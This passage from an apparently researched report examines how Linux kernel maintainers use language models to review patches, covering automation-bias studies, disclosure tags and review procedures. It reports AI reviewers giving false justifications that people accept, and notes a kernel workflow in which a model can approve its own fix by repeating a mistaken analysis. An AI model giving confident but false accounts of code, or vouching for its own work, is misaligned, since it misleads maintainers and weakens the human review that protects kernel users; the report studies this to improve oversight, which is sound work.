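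By August the networking maintainers had access to several frontier models and were running them on each patch to filter out invented findings, according to Hackaday's *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (2026). How well this works depends on how they combine the results. In April Kicinski had noticed that Gemini easily finds mistakes that Claude, Codex and Meta's model missed in the use of DMA, which lets a device access memory without going through the processor. If the maintainers keep only what several models report independently, they will lose those bugs. It would be better to ask another model whether each finding is true. In Liu and Gao's experiment, a model that had overlooked a false assurance could usually refute it when asked directly.

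More checks also cost more, and Kicinski wrote in April that the prompts already used up the whole budget. He would like to build tools that give models the right information at lower cost, but reviewing patches leaves him little time for this.

### Counting the comments that help

Gushchin's announcement and Kicinski's two posts do not show how many comments led an author to change a patch, or how many vulnerabilities the model reviewers missed in daily use. A high rate of changes could mean that the comments are right or that authors accept feedback too readily, since they often adopt incorrect feedback.

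The kernel's public records allow a better study. Researchers could take the patches that Sashiko reviewed in one month, wait a year, and collect those named in the `Fixes:` line of a later patch. For each one, they could look up whether Sashiko had warned about the bug and what the author did next. This would distinguish bugs that Sashiko missed from bugs that it reported and people ignored. To measure false alarms, developers who know the code would also have to check a random sample of Sashiko's comments. Many kernel bugs stay hidden for more than a year, so the study would still make Sashiko look somewhat better than it is.

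### The patches that models add

Gushchin and Brewer (2026) argue in *Lessons from building Sashiko, an agentic code review system* that the speed of code review has always limited large open-source projects. Models that write code faster therefore don't speed up the project. A reviewing model helps only if it does work that a maintainer can then skip. In April, the networking maintainers still had to read the patch and then the model's review.

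Meanwhile, maintainers were receiving more patches from other people's models. For version 7.3, Kicinski estimated that AI drove between a third and a half of 648 networking patches, which amounts to 216 to 324 low-priority patches in one cycle. This estimate is an impression, and he has had to correct one before. In March 2026 he had suspected that AI was behind a batch of networking fixes almost twice the usual size, but he admitted in *Networking for v7.0-rc3* that the data did not necessarily support this.

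Similar loads have been reported in other parts of the kernel, though. LinuxBot's *AI/LLM Patch Craziness Having An Impact On ARM64 Linux Kernel Development* relays a Phoronix report that AI-generated patches had slowed work on the ARM64 processor architecture, causing some features to miss version 7.2. In networking, the developer Andrew Lunn proposed deleting nearly 28,000 lines of drivers for very old hardware. Tom's Hardware reports that these drivers had needed little attention until AI and fuzzing tools began to find defects in them, which maintainers had to investigate whether or not anybody still used the hardware. Deleting unused code may be the most effective response so far, because it removes both the bugs and the work of reviewing their fixes.

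Torvalds views the same flood more favourably. Slashdot's *AI Reviews Bring 'New Normal' to Linux Release Candidates* quotes his message about the seventh test version of Linux 7.2, a stage at which few fixes usually remain. This one had many, a lot of them "due to review by various AI tools". He wasn't thrilled about its size but found nothing particularly scary, and most of the fixes were tiny. This is good evidence that model reviewers find bugs that developers consider worth fixing, even late in a cycle. It does not show how much time the developers spent on findings that didn't lead to fixes.

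Tom's Hardware reported in November, without giving counts, that BPF was seeing more AI-written fixes than new AI reports. This trend also concerns fixes more than reviews. Suppose that 100 people a month report a BPF bug, and 60 of them start to attach a patch. Fixes then outnumber bare reports by 60 to 40, but the maintainer still has 100 bugs to assess and now has 60 patches to review as well. Good patches would still help, because the bugs would get fixed sooner and the maintainer wouldn't have to write the fixes. In April, Gushchin bet that models could write an adequate patch for fewer than half of the problems Sashiko finds, though he added that he might be wildly wrong.

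By 11 November 2026, Stoakes had given up his reviewing duties in memory management. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* quotes him as saying that AI slop was now "pretty much half of what I see, if not more". He was complaining about careless patches, not about Sashiko, which he had found useful in March. But even with a model reviewer reading each of those patches, he still had to read them himself, and memory management has lost an experienced reviewer who could tell when the model was confused.

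## Do people notice when a justification is wrong?

People often don't notice when a justification is wrong. In a 2026 experiment with questions from the US law-school admission test, people who saw a model's explanation for a wrong answer failed to correct it more than half the time. The evidence on patches is thinner, and most of it comes from small studies with older models and ordinary bugs. It concerns people who read the reasons, and Levin had not read them for the swap patch.

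### What counts as relying too much

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people in aviation and monitoring jobs have both overlooked problems that a system failed to flag and acted on its wrong advice. Similarly, a maintainer might merge a faulty patch because the model raised no objection, or an author might change a correct length check in the naming driver because of the model's false comment. The result is over-reliance, which *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) defines as a person's failure to correct an AI system's wrong prediction.

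A reviewer's accuracy can rise while over-reliance gets worse. Suppose that a maintainer judges 100 patches alone, then sees a model's verdicts and judges them again:

| Patches | Maintainer right at first | Maintainer right after seeing the verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 80 where the model is right | 55 | 75 |
| 20 where the model is wrong | 15 | 6 |
| All 100 | 70 | 81 |

Overall, the maintainer improves by 11 patches. But on the patches where the model is wrong, the maintainer gives up 9 of 15 correct judgements. Researchers therefore use two separate measures, which the review *Explain To Decide* (2023) describes:

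- relative AI reliance = wrong first judgements corrected after right advice / all wrong first judgements followed by right advice = 20 / 25 = 80 percent
- relative self-reliance = right first judgements kept despite wrong advice / all right first judgements followed by wrong advice = 6 / 15 = 40 percent

Both measures leave out cases where the person and the system agreed from the start. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) points out that such cases do not clearly show whether the person relied on the system.

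Published rates of automation bias are hard to compare because researchers divide by different totals. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts used AI support to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. They abandoned a right judgement after seeing wrong AI output in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7 percent. But the 560 include cases where the AI was right, so the rate must be higher among cases where the expert was right and the AI was wrong. Experts corrected a wrong judgement after seeing right output in only 29 assessments. Time pressure did not make them abandon right judgements more often, but it made the resulting errors larger.

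How often people accept wrong answers also depends on how hard the questions are. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that when a model gave no explanation or sources, people agreed with 78.2 percent of its wrong answers and 67.2 percent of its right ones. But the researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right. Participants probably found many of the wrong answers plausible regardless of what the model said. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) avoids this problem by counting only wrong advice on easy tasks. It estimates that 18.2 percent of the general public and 8.3 percent of US military cadets would follow such advice.

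A good tool makes too few mistakes to study in a short experiment, so researchers sometimes add some deliberately. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025) had 167 security analysts sort 25 emails each, and created false AI verdicts that marked some phishing emails as safe and some safe emails as phishing.

Maintainers may be better at noticing wrong justifications than the volunteers in many of these studies. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on their own kind of work, and the bias was much weaker in the other studies that did so. The survey suggests that many participants in the remaining studies had no incentive to check. Maintainers have an incentive, but they may lack the time. In an experiment with 2,784 people,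 cited in the International AI Safety Report, participants corrected fewer wrong AI suggestions when a correction took extra effort.

### Reviewers look where the model points

The most detailed experiment on code review is by Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*. They planted 48 problems in 12 small Java and Python programs, from duplicated code to logic errors. The 29 participants, nearly all working developers, reviewed programs under three conditions, with 24 reviews in each:

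- They worked alone.
- They started from a review by GPT-4, which they could edit, delete or extend.
- They started from a review that listed every planted problem. The researchers had written it themselves but presented it as automatic.

Reviewers who started from GPT-4's comments found a median of 50 percent of the planted problems, the same as those who worked alone. The reviewers given comments reported more problems in total, but the additional ones were mostly minor. They saved no time and were no more confident.

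Developers given GPT-4's review also searched less widely. Together they commented on 371 different lines, compared with 484 for developers working alone. On one program, three reviewers with GPT-4's comments made only three comments at places that neither of the others had mentioned, while three unaided reviewers made eight.

The developers seem to have found few of the problems that GPT-4 missed. GPT-4's reviews contained an average of 42 percent of the planted problems, and the final reviews contained 50 percent. If the developers kept everything GPT-4 had found, they caught only about one in seven of the problems it had missed (8 of the remaining 58 percentage points). This estimate is rough because it combines an average with a median. The missed problems may also have been harder to find, but not all of them were subtle. For example, GPT-4 overlooked a converter that used base 8 instead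 of base 16 for hexadecimal numbers.

Reviewers who received the perfect review usually reported all the planted problems, but they didn't finish faster, because they still had to understand each comment and check it against the code. That checking is encouraging, but the review contained no false comments, so the result doesn't show whether they would have noticed one. Those who received GPT-4's review kept 7.1 of its 8.8 comments on average. The researchers read this as a sign that reviewers considered most of the comments valid, but it doesn't show that the comments were valid.

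The experiment is too small to rule out a real effect on detection. Given the published margin of error, GPT-4's help could have halved or doubled the odds of finding a planted problem. GPT-4 is also far behind current models, and a better reviewer would leave fewer problems for people to miss. The effect on people's attention does not depend on the model's quality in the same way, since it also appeared with the perfect review. In October 2026, Yang and colleagues, who built CRBugBench, still cited findings like these as a reason not to trust model-written reviews too much.

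Developers don't necessarily prefer what helps them find bugs. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), a study at the Swedish company WirelessCar, compared a tool that shows a model's review at the start with one that answers questions on demand. Developers generally preferred to see the review first, although this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. But seeing the review first narrowed reviewers' search in Tufano's experiment, and Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the automatic review only after the person has submitted their own comments.

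In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 46 percent of the developers surveyed often worried that over-reliance on AI would make reviews shallower. Respondents offered useful strategies for the other severe problems they reported, but none for this one.

The security experiment closest to this question is still at an early stage. In *Helpful or Harmful?*, Biolo, Tezza and colleagues (2026) plan to have 60 freelance developers repair vulnerable Python programs, with and without a model. Participants will be able to run the visible tests as often as they like. After they submit a patch, hidden tests will check whether the flaw can be exploited in other ways. A patch that passes the visible functional tests but fails any security test will count as a "fake fix".

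The researchers expect more fake fixes when people use a model, but a pilot found fewer. Eight doctoral students wrote 16 patches with the small model GPT-4o mini and 16 without it. Without the model, two patches were fake fixes and seven passed the security tests. With it, none were fake fixes and eight passed. These differences mean little with so few participants, who were also writing patches, whereas a maintainer has to judge someone else's.

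### When explanations help

Researchers disagree about whether explanations make people better at rejecting wrong advice. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites work in which explanations made people accept more recommendations, both right and wrong, without improving how well person and machine performed together. *Explain To Decide* describes an experiment, using the two measures above, in which explanations affected relative AI reliance but had no significant effect on relative self-reliance. In the example of the 100 patches, the maintainer would correct more of the 25 early mistakes but still abandon 9 of 15 right judgements.

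*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* proposes that people choose between doing the task alone, which is slow; accepting the advice, which is risky; and checking the explanation. If checking takes nearly as long as doing the task, they tend to accept the advice. If the explanation makes checking much easier, checking becomes the best option and over-reliance falls. The paper reports evidence that this happens even when nobody is forced to think harder.

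The law-school test supports their view. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered its questions with a model's answer in front of them and one of four kinds of support:

| What participants saw | Agreed with right advice | Recovered from wrong advice | Right answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
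| The answer with probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| The answer with an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| The answer with a model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The model's explanations improved the results in both relevant columns. The figures also imply that the model's advice was right 60 percent of the time, so only the group with model-written explanations did better than someone would have done by accepting every answer. Even that group failed to recover from 52.5 percent of the wrong advice.

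Questions of this kind suit explanations well because everything a reader needs to check the argument is on the page. Some claims about patches can be checked as easily. A reader can refute the false diagnosis of the naming driver, that `len` can be negative, in a minute by looking at the line where `len` gets its value. But the claims that decide whether a patch is safe usually concern code the reader can't see. To check that "callers handle the error properly" in an older kernel, a maintainer has to open that kernel, find every caller and follow each one. This is most of the work of reviewing the backport, so a prose justification usually meets the condition under which explanations make people more likely to accept wrong advice.

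The closest test with patches is older and gave mixed results. *Explainable Automated Debugging via Large Language Model-driven Scientific Debugging* (2023) asked developers to judge patches with and without explanations from AutoSD, a tool that forms hypotheses about a bug and tests them. With explanations, developers were more accurate on five of six real bugs, including two for which the patch was wrong, and took about the same time. Explanations helped on only two of the six other problems. On one of those six, the developers who answered wrongly had accepted AutoSD's reasoning without much scrutiny. AutoSD's explanations include test results, which makes them easier to check than AUTOSEL's prose, so maintainers may not do as well with AUTOSEL's explanations.

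Other forms of help can work better than a fuller explanation. *Is That Clear?* cites findings that sources help people reject wrong answers and that questions designed to make users think help them recognise flawed claims. Methods that slow people down can also reduce over-reliance, but people like them less. A project that chooses its review tool based on developers' preferences may therefore choose one that makes mistakes harder to notice.

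### Twice the patches, fewer human comments

Time for checking gets scarcer when models also write the code. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed a software company whose technical head had set a target of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer. Their data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The first row of the table is based on the 564 developers who were active for at least three months:

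| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a comment written by a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated review | 19% | 84% |

Output per developer rose to 2.09 times its earlier level, but after allowing for company-wide changes, He and colleagues estimated that AI had raised it by a factor of 1.46. The company also had more active developers, so total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times.

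The company now had 310 pull requests for every 100 it had before. Based on the percentages in the table, the number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65, while the number that went through without any human review rose roughly ninefold, from about 11 to 99.

Reviewers' attention declined across the whole company, but they were at least as careful with AI-written code as with other code. Among pull requests by the same author in the same month, those the company had labelled as AI-written were just as likely to get a human review, received about 9 percent more human comments and took about 20 percent longer from first review to merge.

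The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is fair evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, because people would have noticed and undone the new code if it had regularly broken the product.

Revert rates, however, miss undetected security holes, because people revert a change only once they know it is bad. Suppose a company merges 1,000 changes, reverts 20 of them for ordinary faults, and lets in 10 security holes, one of which is found and reverted within the study period. The revert rate is 2.1 percent. If weaker review doubles the number of holes to 20 and two are found and reverted, the rate rises only to 2.2 percent, which leaves out the other 18 holes.

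Developers also repair many bad changes without reverting them. Wysocki's urgent fix for hibernation, for example, was a new patch that came 76 days after he had accepted the faulty one. Neither a count of reverts nor a search for fixes within two weeks would have caught this mistake. The vulnerability in plexus-utils stayed open for more than nine years after its first fix, but He and colleagues could follow the company's newest code for only weeks. They acknowledge that their measures miss defects and that they cannot rule out a decline in quality.

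The company is unusual in having no limits on its spending on AI tools, but there are similar signs elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80 percent of the pull requests without traces of AI, and the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with traces. Weighting the figures by contributor removed the gap, so a few very active people may account for it. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), most of the open-source pull requests that people had written with AI closed without an explicit review. Contributors who owned little of the code got theirs approved faster and with less scrutiny than core developers did.

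### What people miss without a model

The obvious reply is that human review was never reliable in the first place. Two experiments with unaided reviewers largely bear this out.

Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, asked 146 people, most of them software developers, to review a Java change of about 140 lines. Some received a version with an SQL injection, a famous flaw that lets an attacker slip commands into a database query. The others received a version that accepted a number without checking its limits, so that a negative value gave the user an unfair benefit. The naming driver's bug belongs to the same family. After the first review, the researchers warned everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, and those who had missed it could look again:

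| Flaw | Found in the first review | Found only after the warning | Never found |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 52 of 80 | 13 | 15 |
| Missing check on a number | 14 of 66 | 7 | 45 |

In the first review, 35 percent of reviewers missed the SQL injection, a textbook attack, and 79 percent missed the absent check. (The paper's text says 18 percent found the absent check, but its table gives 14 of 66, or 21 percent.) CodeRabbit also did badly at spotting absent checks.

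People miss security flaws partly because they aren't looking for them. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) planted two flaws in another change: a log entry that revealed a user's password, and the use of MD5 to protect passwords. Of 33 people who received no special instructions, 1 found the first flaw and 7 found the second. Of 41 people who were asked to look for security problems, 19 found the first and 25 found the second. Adding a checklist to this request made no significant difference. Reviewers seem to spend little time on security unless somebody asks them to. *Security Defect Detection via Code Review* (2023) found that security defects made up less than 1 percent of review discussions in OpenStack and Qt.

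The participants were volunteers reviewing unfamiliar code on a website, so experienced maintainers should do better on code they know. A project with several reviewers should also miss less than any one of them. It is hard to get a better figure from records of real reviews. *An Insight into Security Code Review with LLMs* (2024) describes a set of 890 reviews from Chromium OS, 374 of which missed a security defect. The researchers assembled the set to compare good reviews with bad ones, so that 42 percent doesn't measure how often reviewers miss security defects.

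These results are a strong reason not to judge model reviewers against a careful human who finds everything. Grok 4.6 failed to diagnose 22 percent of the vulnerabilities in SecPRBench. That benchmark is too different from these experiments for a direct comparison, but it seems unlikely that the people in them would have done better.

But the same results weaken the usual defence of model-written justifications, that a person will verify them. Of the 52 people who did not notice that the check was missing, 45 still could not find the problem after being warned that the code was vulnerable. Someone reading a false justification is instead told that the check is there.

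## What should people check, and who answers for the result?

Readers often miss a false justification, so a project can't just tell its reviewers to read carefully. It has to decide which claims someone must check and who is responsible if no one does. The Linux kernel has clear rules about responsibility but fewer about checking, and most of its checking rules apply to models that write code or find bugs, not to models that review other people's patches.

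### Only people sign

At their 2025 summit, kernel maintainers agreed that a person must answer for every patch, that purely machine-generated submissions are unwelcome, and that contributors should disclose their tools. Levin promised to document this policy but not to enforce it, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached*. The policy came out with Linux 7.0.

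*AI Coding Assistants*, a page in the Linux kernel documentation, allows only people to add the `Signed-off-by:` line. Whoever submits a patch must review all the AI-generated code in it, make sure its licence is compatible, sign the patch and take full responsibility for it. Formally, the signature certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin, which states that the contributor has the right to submit the code, not that the code is correct.

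The Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* goes further. Contributors must understand and be able to defend everything they submit, and if they can't, maintainers may reject the patch without a detailed review. The guidelines cover model-written patch messages as well as code, but they don't mention explanations like AUTOSEL's. Levin's email about the swap patch would have failed their standard, because he could not defend an explanation he hadn't read.

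*AI Coding Assistants* also sets out nine steps for an assistant that finds and fixes bugs. For any bug that isn't trivial, the assistant must try to write a reproducer, and stop if the bug isn't real. It then writes and tests a fix and lists whatever it could not build, test or reproduce, but it must never send anything itself.

Two of these steps can let a false diagnosis go unnoticed. The assistant may verify its fix by repeating its analysis instead of running the reproducer, so a model that misunderstood the bug can approve its own repair. The document also recommends writing the fix in the session that found the bug, because the model still has its earlier reasoning. This may well produce better fixes, but it also carries over any mistake in that reasoning. If a reproducer exists, the reviewer should ask for its output.

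### The disclosure tag that failed

The policy originally required contributors to disclose a model's help with an `Assisted-by:` line. By November 2026 that requirement had disappeared from the documentation.

Developers had argued about the tag since 2025. LWN, a news site for Linux developers, reported that David Alan Gilbert wanted a `Generated-by:` line, which would also have covered older tools that rewrite code by fixed rules. Levin preferred the existing `Co-developed-by:`. A later proposal, *[PATCH] docs*, warned contributors that leaving out `Assisted-by:` "may impede the acceptance of your work".

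At first the line had to name the model and its version. Corbet recalled that this was meant to let developers find a model's patches if a court ruled against it on copyright, or if it turned out to be prone to certain security flaws. He could not say whether the names would ever prove useful for either purpose. Christian Brauner, another maintainer, thought the names were free advertising, and his change shortened the line to `Assisted-by: LLM`. Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, circulated it in July and noted that at least one maintainer was already deleting the tags before applying patches. The shorter line was a loss for security, because if somebody later discovers that one model regularly omits length checks, the tag will not help them find its patches.

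Few contributors used the tag. LinuxStans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* relays a count of 1,884 tagged changes among 18,533 in the 7.3 cycle, or about 10 percent. Dave Airlie, who maintains the kernel's graphics code, guessed that roughly 90 percent of contributors use models. Even if models had helped with only half of the patches, about 44 percent of the untagged ones would have had that help, so a reviewer could infer almost nothing from a missing tag.

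The maintainers agreed to drop the tag at their summit on 8 October 2026. The developer Laurent Pinchart objected that a policy makes the project's expectations clear even if some people cheat, and feared that contributors would now resist questions from maintainers about AI use. Torvalds answered that he expects people to understand what they are doing, whatever tools they use. He also assured Pinchart that the project isn't trying to push out developers who choose to work without models.

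Under the guidelines, contributors are still supposed to disclose a model's help by describing in the patch message or cover letter which tools they used, for which parts, with what prompts, and how they tested the result. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* notes that the plan to remove the tag left these guidelines unchanged. Such a description is more useful than the tag because a reviewer who knows that a model wrote the locking code, for example, can check that code first. But contributors who didn't add the tag when it was required will probably not write a longer description either.

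One exchange in July shows how disclosure tends to work in practice. A contributor sent 61 patches for a wireless driver, and only admitted that a model had suggested changes and drafted some of the messages after Kroah-Hartman first responded. Kroah-Hartman replied that the contributor should have disclosed this in the patches.

Neither document asks a maintainer to disclose that a model influenced a verdict, so a person can rely on a "safe to merge" from Sashiko without leaving any record of it. In the July debate over the tag, the developer Jori Koolstra, quoted by Stoakes, asked whether Sashiko would need a tag too.

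### Labels and opt-outs for AUTOSEL

AUTOSEL's emails of April 2026 don't use the "LLM Analysis:" label that Levin had promised, but they carry a blunter warning that serves the same purpose, so readers should no longer mistake the text for a person's opinion.

But the warning is the same on every email, so it doesn't help a reader decide which claims to distrust. It also doesn't show whether Levin or anyone else has read the explanation. A line such as "Nobody has checked these claims" would be more useful, especially if Levin replaced it once somebody had checked them.

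Maintainers can ask Levin to leave out their subsystems, and he can exclude individual authors. This reduces unwanted email but doesn't make the remaining proposals more accurate. Developers can't opt out for code they change but don't maintain, and an excluded author may still get emails about other people's patches.

If a subsystem opts out of AUTOSEL and its developers forget to tag a security fix, the vulnerability may remain in every stable tree, leaving users of older kernels exposed. Opting out is reasonable for maintainers who tag their fixes reliably. They could check this once a year by running AUTOSEL privately on their own commits and counting the fixes they failed to tag.

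### Rules that ask for evidence

The kernel's rules for security reports address false reasons more directly. Tarreau proposed them in April 2026 because unverified AI reports often lacked context, contained speculation about the impact and wasted maintainers' time. Under the May version, *[PATCH v2 3/3] Documentation*, reports should be in plain text and include a thoroughly tested reproducer and verifiable facts about what the bug allows.

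For the naming driver, the reporter can state as fact that a program able to open the device can write up to 223 bytes beyond the buffer, because someone can confirm it by sending a 255-byte name. Saying that attackers could take over millions of machines is speculation unless the reporter shows who can open the device and how the overflow leads to control.

The guide's November revision also sends fixes for bugs found with AI through public review, because researchers using AI often find the same bug on the same day, so secrecy protects nobody. The reproducer still goes privately to the maintainers, and the patch message leaves out details that would help an attacker. According to Help Net Security, a report will probably be dropped if the reporter doesn't answer questions within seven days. This should discourage people from forwarding model findings they don't understand.

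Keeping the reproducer private makes sense but may complicate backporting. A stable maintainer who receives only the public patch can't replay the attack on an older kernel, and neither can AUTOSEL. Somebody has to ask the subsystem's maintainer for the reproducer, or somebody who already has it has to run it on the older kernel for the stable maintainer.

The strictest rule applies to `drivers/staging/`, a part of the kernel where newcomers learn by cleaning up code. In August 2026 Kroah-Hartman stopped accepting model-written patches there. Linux Pro Magazine's *The Linux Kernel Dev Staging Area Now Rejects AI-Generated Patches* (2026) quotes him explaining that using a model for the clean-ups defeats the purpose of the area. It's FOSS also reports his warning that he can easily spot people who hide their use of a model.

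He makes an exception for security fixes if the submitter has tested them on the hardware the driver controls. The testing requirement protects users from plausible fixes that don't work, but it can also leave a real hole open if the person who found it doesn't own the device. Reporting the hole without a patch is then probably the best option.

### How other projects differ

Some projects ban model-written code. NetBSD, another free operating system, has done so since 2024, and the computer maker System76 bans AI content from its COSMIC desktop, according to *Линус Торвальдс отменил обязательную маркировку ИИ-кода в Linux* (2026). When contributors obey a ban, maintainers don't have to review model-written patches or worry about their copyright status. But a ban is hard to enforce on contributors who lie, and it doesn't stop attackers from using models to search the project's code.

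Hackaday's *New Linux Kernel Rules Put The Onus On Humans* (2026) describes two narrower responses. Mesa, which develops graphics drivers, allows generated code if the contributor understands it, which is close to Torvalds's position. The developers of curl, a data transfer tool, stopped paying for bug reports because of careless AI submissions. This removes one motive for sending such reports without requiring proof of who used a model.

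A draft Debian general resolution, reported by LWN, would require contributors to label AI-generated work and take full responsibility for its technical merit and security. It would also forbid giving AI tools private information, including security reports that are still secret. A reviewer who pastes an unpublished vulnerability into a commercial model discloses it to another company, even if the resulting review is perfect. Labels and signatures don't prevent this disclosure.

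### Is a responsible person enough?

Levin's defence of his AUTOSEL email and Torvalds's rejection of disclosure rules rest on a similar idea, that the tool matters little because a named person answers for the patch. A developer in the July debate about the attribution rule wrote that they only wanted a proper patch that passed their review.

This position has a lot of merit, because people have always made mistakes and a project can judge a patch without knowing how its author wrote it. Torvalds mocked the alternative by suggesting that Pinchart give up compilers, since they too hide what the machine does. The comparison with compilers is weaker for a model's justifications. Thousands of people run the same compiler and report its errors, whereas a model's false claim may appear in only one email and differ on the next run.

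In October, Torvalds was dealing with a reported bug in code he found too obscure to follow, so he used a model to make sense of it. LinuxStans reports that a test program then confirmed the bug and found three more, all dating from 2013. He didn't have to trust the model's account of the code, because the test could show whether the bugs were real.

Machek takes the opposing view, and complained that Levin signed patches without checking them. The swap patch doesn't prove that unchecked patches get into the kernel, but his general point is sound, because a signer who hasn't checked a patch will approve a bad one as readily as a good one.

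Holding the signer responsible improves a patch only if they expect mistakes to be found and care about the consequences. Some mistakes, like the gap in plexus-utils, go unnoticed for years. Linux 7.3 had nearly 800 first-time contributors, some of whom will never send another patch and have little reputation to lose. Torvalds advised maintainers to give low priority to patches from people who know neither the kernel nor their tools. That makes sense for those patches, but it doesn't help when an experienced maintainer is short of time.

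Requiring the signer to read the model's reasons would not solve the problem either, because people who read a false explanation often believe it. Before signing, the signer should check the few facts that decide whether the patch is safe, or know who checked them. This matters much more than whether they read the model's text. By this standard, Levin could ignore the explanation of the swap patch, but before the patch entered 6.15, somebody had to check when swap is turned off and on. His sign-off could not show that anyone had, because the patch was only a proposal when he signed it. Signing only when the patch goes into a stable tree would be clearer.

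An experiment could settle much of this dispute. Researchers would take old patches that were proposed for the stable tree and whose later history is known, including some that caused regressions. They would assign them at random to two groups of maintainers who don't remember them. The first group would decide as they do now. The second would have to write down and check the facts their decision depends on before signing off. The researchers would count how many bad patches each group accepted, how many good ones it rejected and how many minutes it spent.

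If 5 percent of the patches caused regressions that got past the first group and checking halved that share, the study would need about 900 patches in each group to detect the difference reliably. The stable trees take in 1,800 changes in about five weeks, so there would be enough patches, but there might not be enough maintainers with time to spare. If both groups accepted equally many bad patches, a responsible person would be enough and the extra checks would be unnecessary. A large difference would support Machek's position.

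### How long to wait before backporting

The kernel's two documents on AI tools set no waiting time for backports. A two-week wait would have been just long enough for people to find the first mistake in the swap patch, but they would not have found the deletion of the hibernation call even within a full release cycle.

Waiting also leaves the original bug in place. Let p be the chance that a wait of d days reveals a serious regression, R the harm that this regression would do, and E the harm from each extra day with the bug. Waiting is worthwhile if:

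p × R > d × E

Suppose a 63-day wait has a 2 percent chance of revealing a serious regression. Waiting is then worthwhile only if the regression would do more than 3,150 times as much harm as one more day with the bug (63 / 0.02). It may have been worthwhile for the suspend failure, because AMD users had lived with it for years and a mistake in hibernation can destroy data, but it almost certainly isn't for a hole that attackers already use.

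A reasonable default wait is one release cycle for ordinary fixes and two weeks for fixes to security holes that nobody is known to be exploiting, with no fixed wait for holes under attack. These periods are based on judgement, not measurement. For an urgent fix, tests on each older kernel have to replace what people would have learned during a wait.

Waiting does little good if nobody checks what happened in the meantime. Before applying a backport, the stable maintainer should search for later patches whose `Fixes:` line names it. The maintainer should also read the mailing-list discussion, because a correction may not have reached Torvalds's tree yet, as with Gleixner's timer patch.

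### A review procedure

The table applies the rules and evidence to the four decisions. "Rule" means the kernel's documentation already requires the step, at least for AI-assisted work. "Tested" means somebody has measured how well the step works, though often outside the kernel. "Inference" means the step follows from the evidence but nobody has tested it as part of a procedure.

| Step | Is it safe to merge? | Should it go into an older tree? | Is it a security fix? | Does the repair work? |
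|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the model may do alone | List possible bugs (tested) | Rank patches and propose some (inference) | Flag likely fixes for memory bugs (tested) | Look for attacks that still work (tested) |
| What a person checks in the code | Any claim that something is harmless, redundant or already checked (inference) | Whether the tree has the bug, whether callers can handle the change, and whether a later fix is missing (inference) | What the defect is and who can trigger it (rule) | Every path to the defect, including similar functions (inference) |
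| What somebody runs | A build without new warnings (rule), then the subsystem's tests (inference) | A build, tests and the reproducer on that tree (tested) | The reproducer on the unpatched kernel (rule) | The reproducer before and after (inference), more attacks (tested), and values near the limit (inference) |
| How long to wait before backporting | Does not apply | From no fixed wait to one release cycle, depending on urgency (inference) | No wait for the label (inference) | Until the search for other attacks is over (inference) |
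| Who signs | The submitter (rule) and the maintainer who merges it (inference) | The stable maintainer who applies it (inference) | A named member of the CVE team (inference) | The submitter (rule) and a named person who ran the tests (inference) |

Sashiko found about half of the bugs in its test, DualLM's flags were right about four times in five, and P2Patch's agent sometimes failed to find an attack that existed. A model may do these jobs alone because a person still decides what to do with the results. None of these figures justifies treating a patch as approved because a model reported no problem.

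The table lists replaying an attack before and after the patch as only an inference because the kernel's rule allows a repeated analysis instead. The entry about who can trigger a bug is a rule for bugs found with AI. Under that rule, the assistant compares the bug with the kernel's threat model, which describes the attacks the kernel is supposed to resist, and the reporter reviews the result.

Reviewers tend to focus on what a model mentions, so they should write down what has to be true for the patch to be correct before they read the model's reasons. For a backport, three short questions are often enough: where is the bug, what else does the patch change, and what does this older tree do differently? Reviewers can then use the model's explanation to look for anything they left out.

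### The procedure applied to the length check

The invented patch for the naming driver rejects names longer than 32 bytes. Suppose a model recommends merging it, backporting it to two older trees and listing it as a security fix. Suppose the model also gives the same false reason as before, that the length can be negative.

To decide whether the patch is safe to merge, a person reads the line where `len` gets its value. That line rules out the negative lengths the model described and confirms the real bug, which the patch fixes. The person then reads every caller of `demo_set_name()` to check that it can handle an error, and in the current kernel they all can. A search of the driver finds no other function that copies names.

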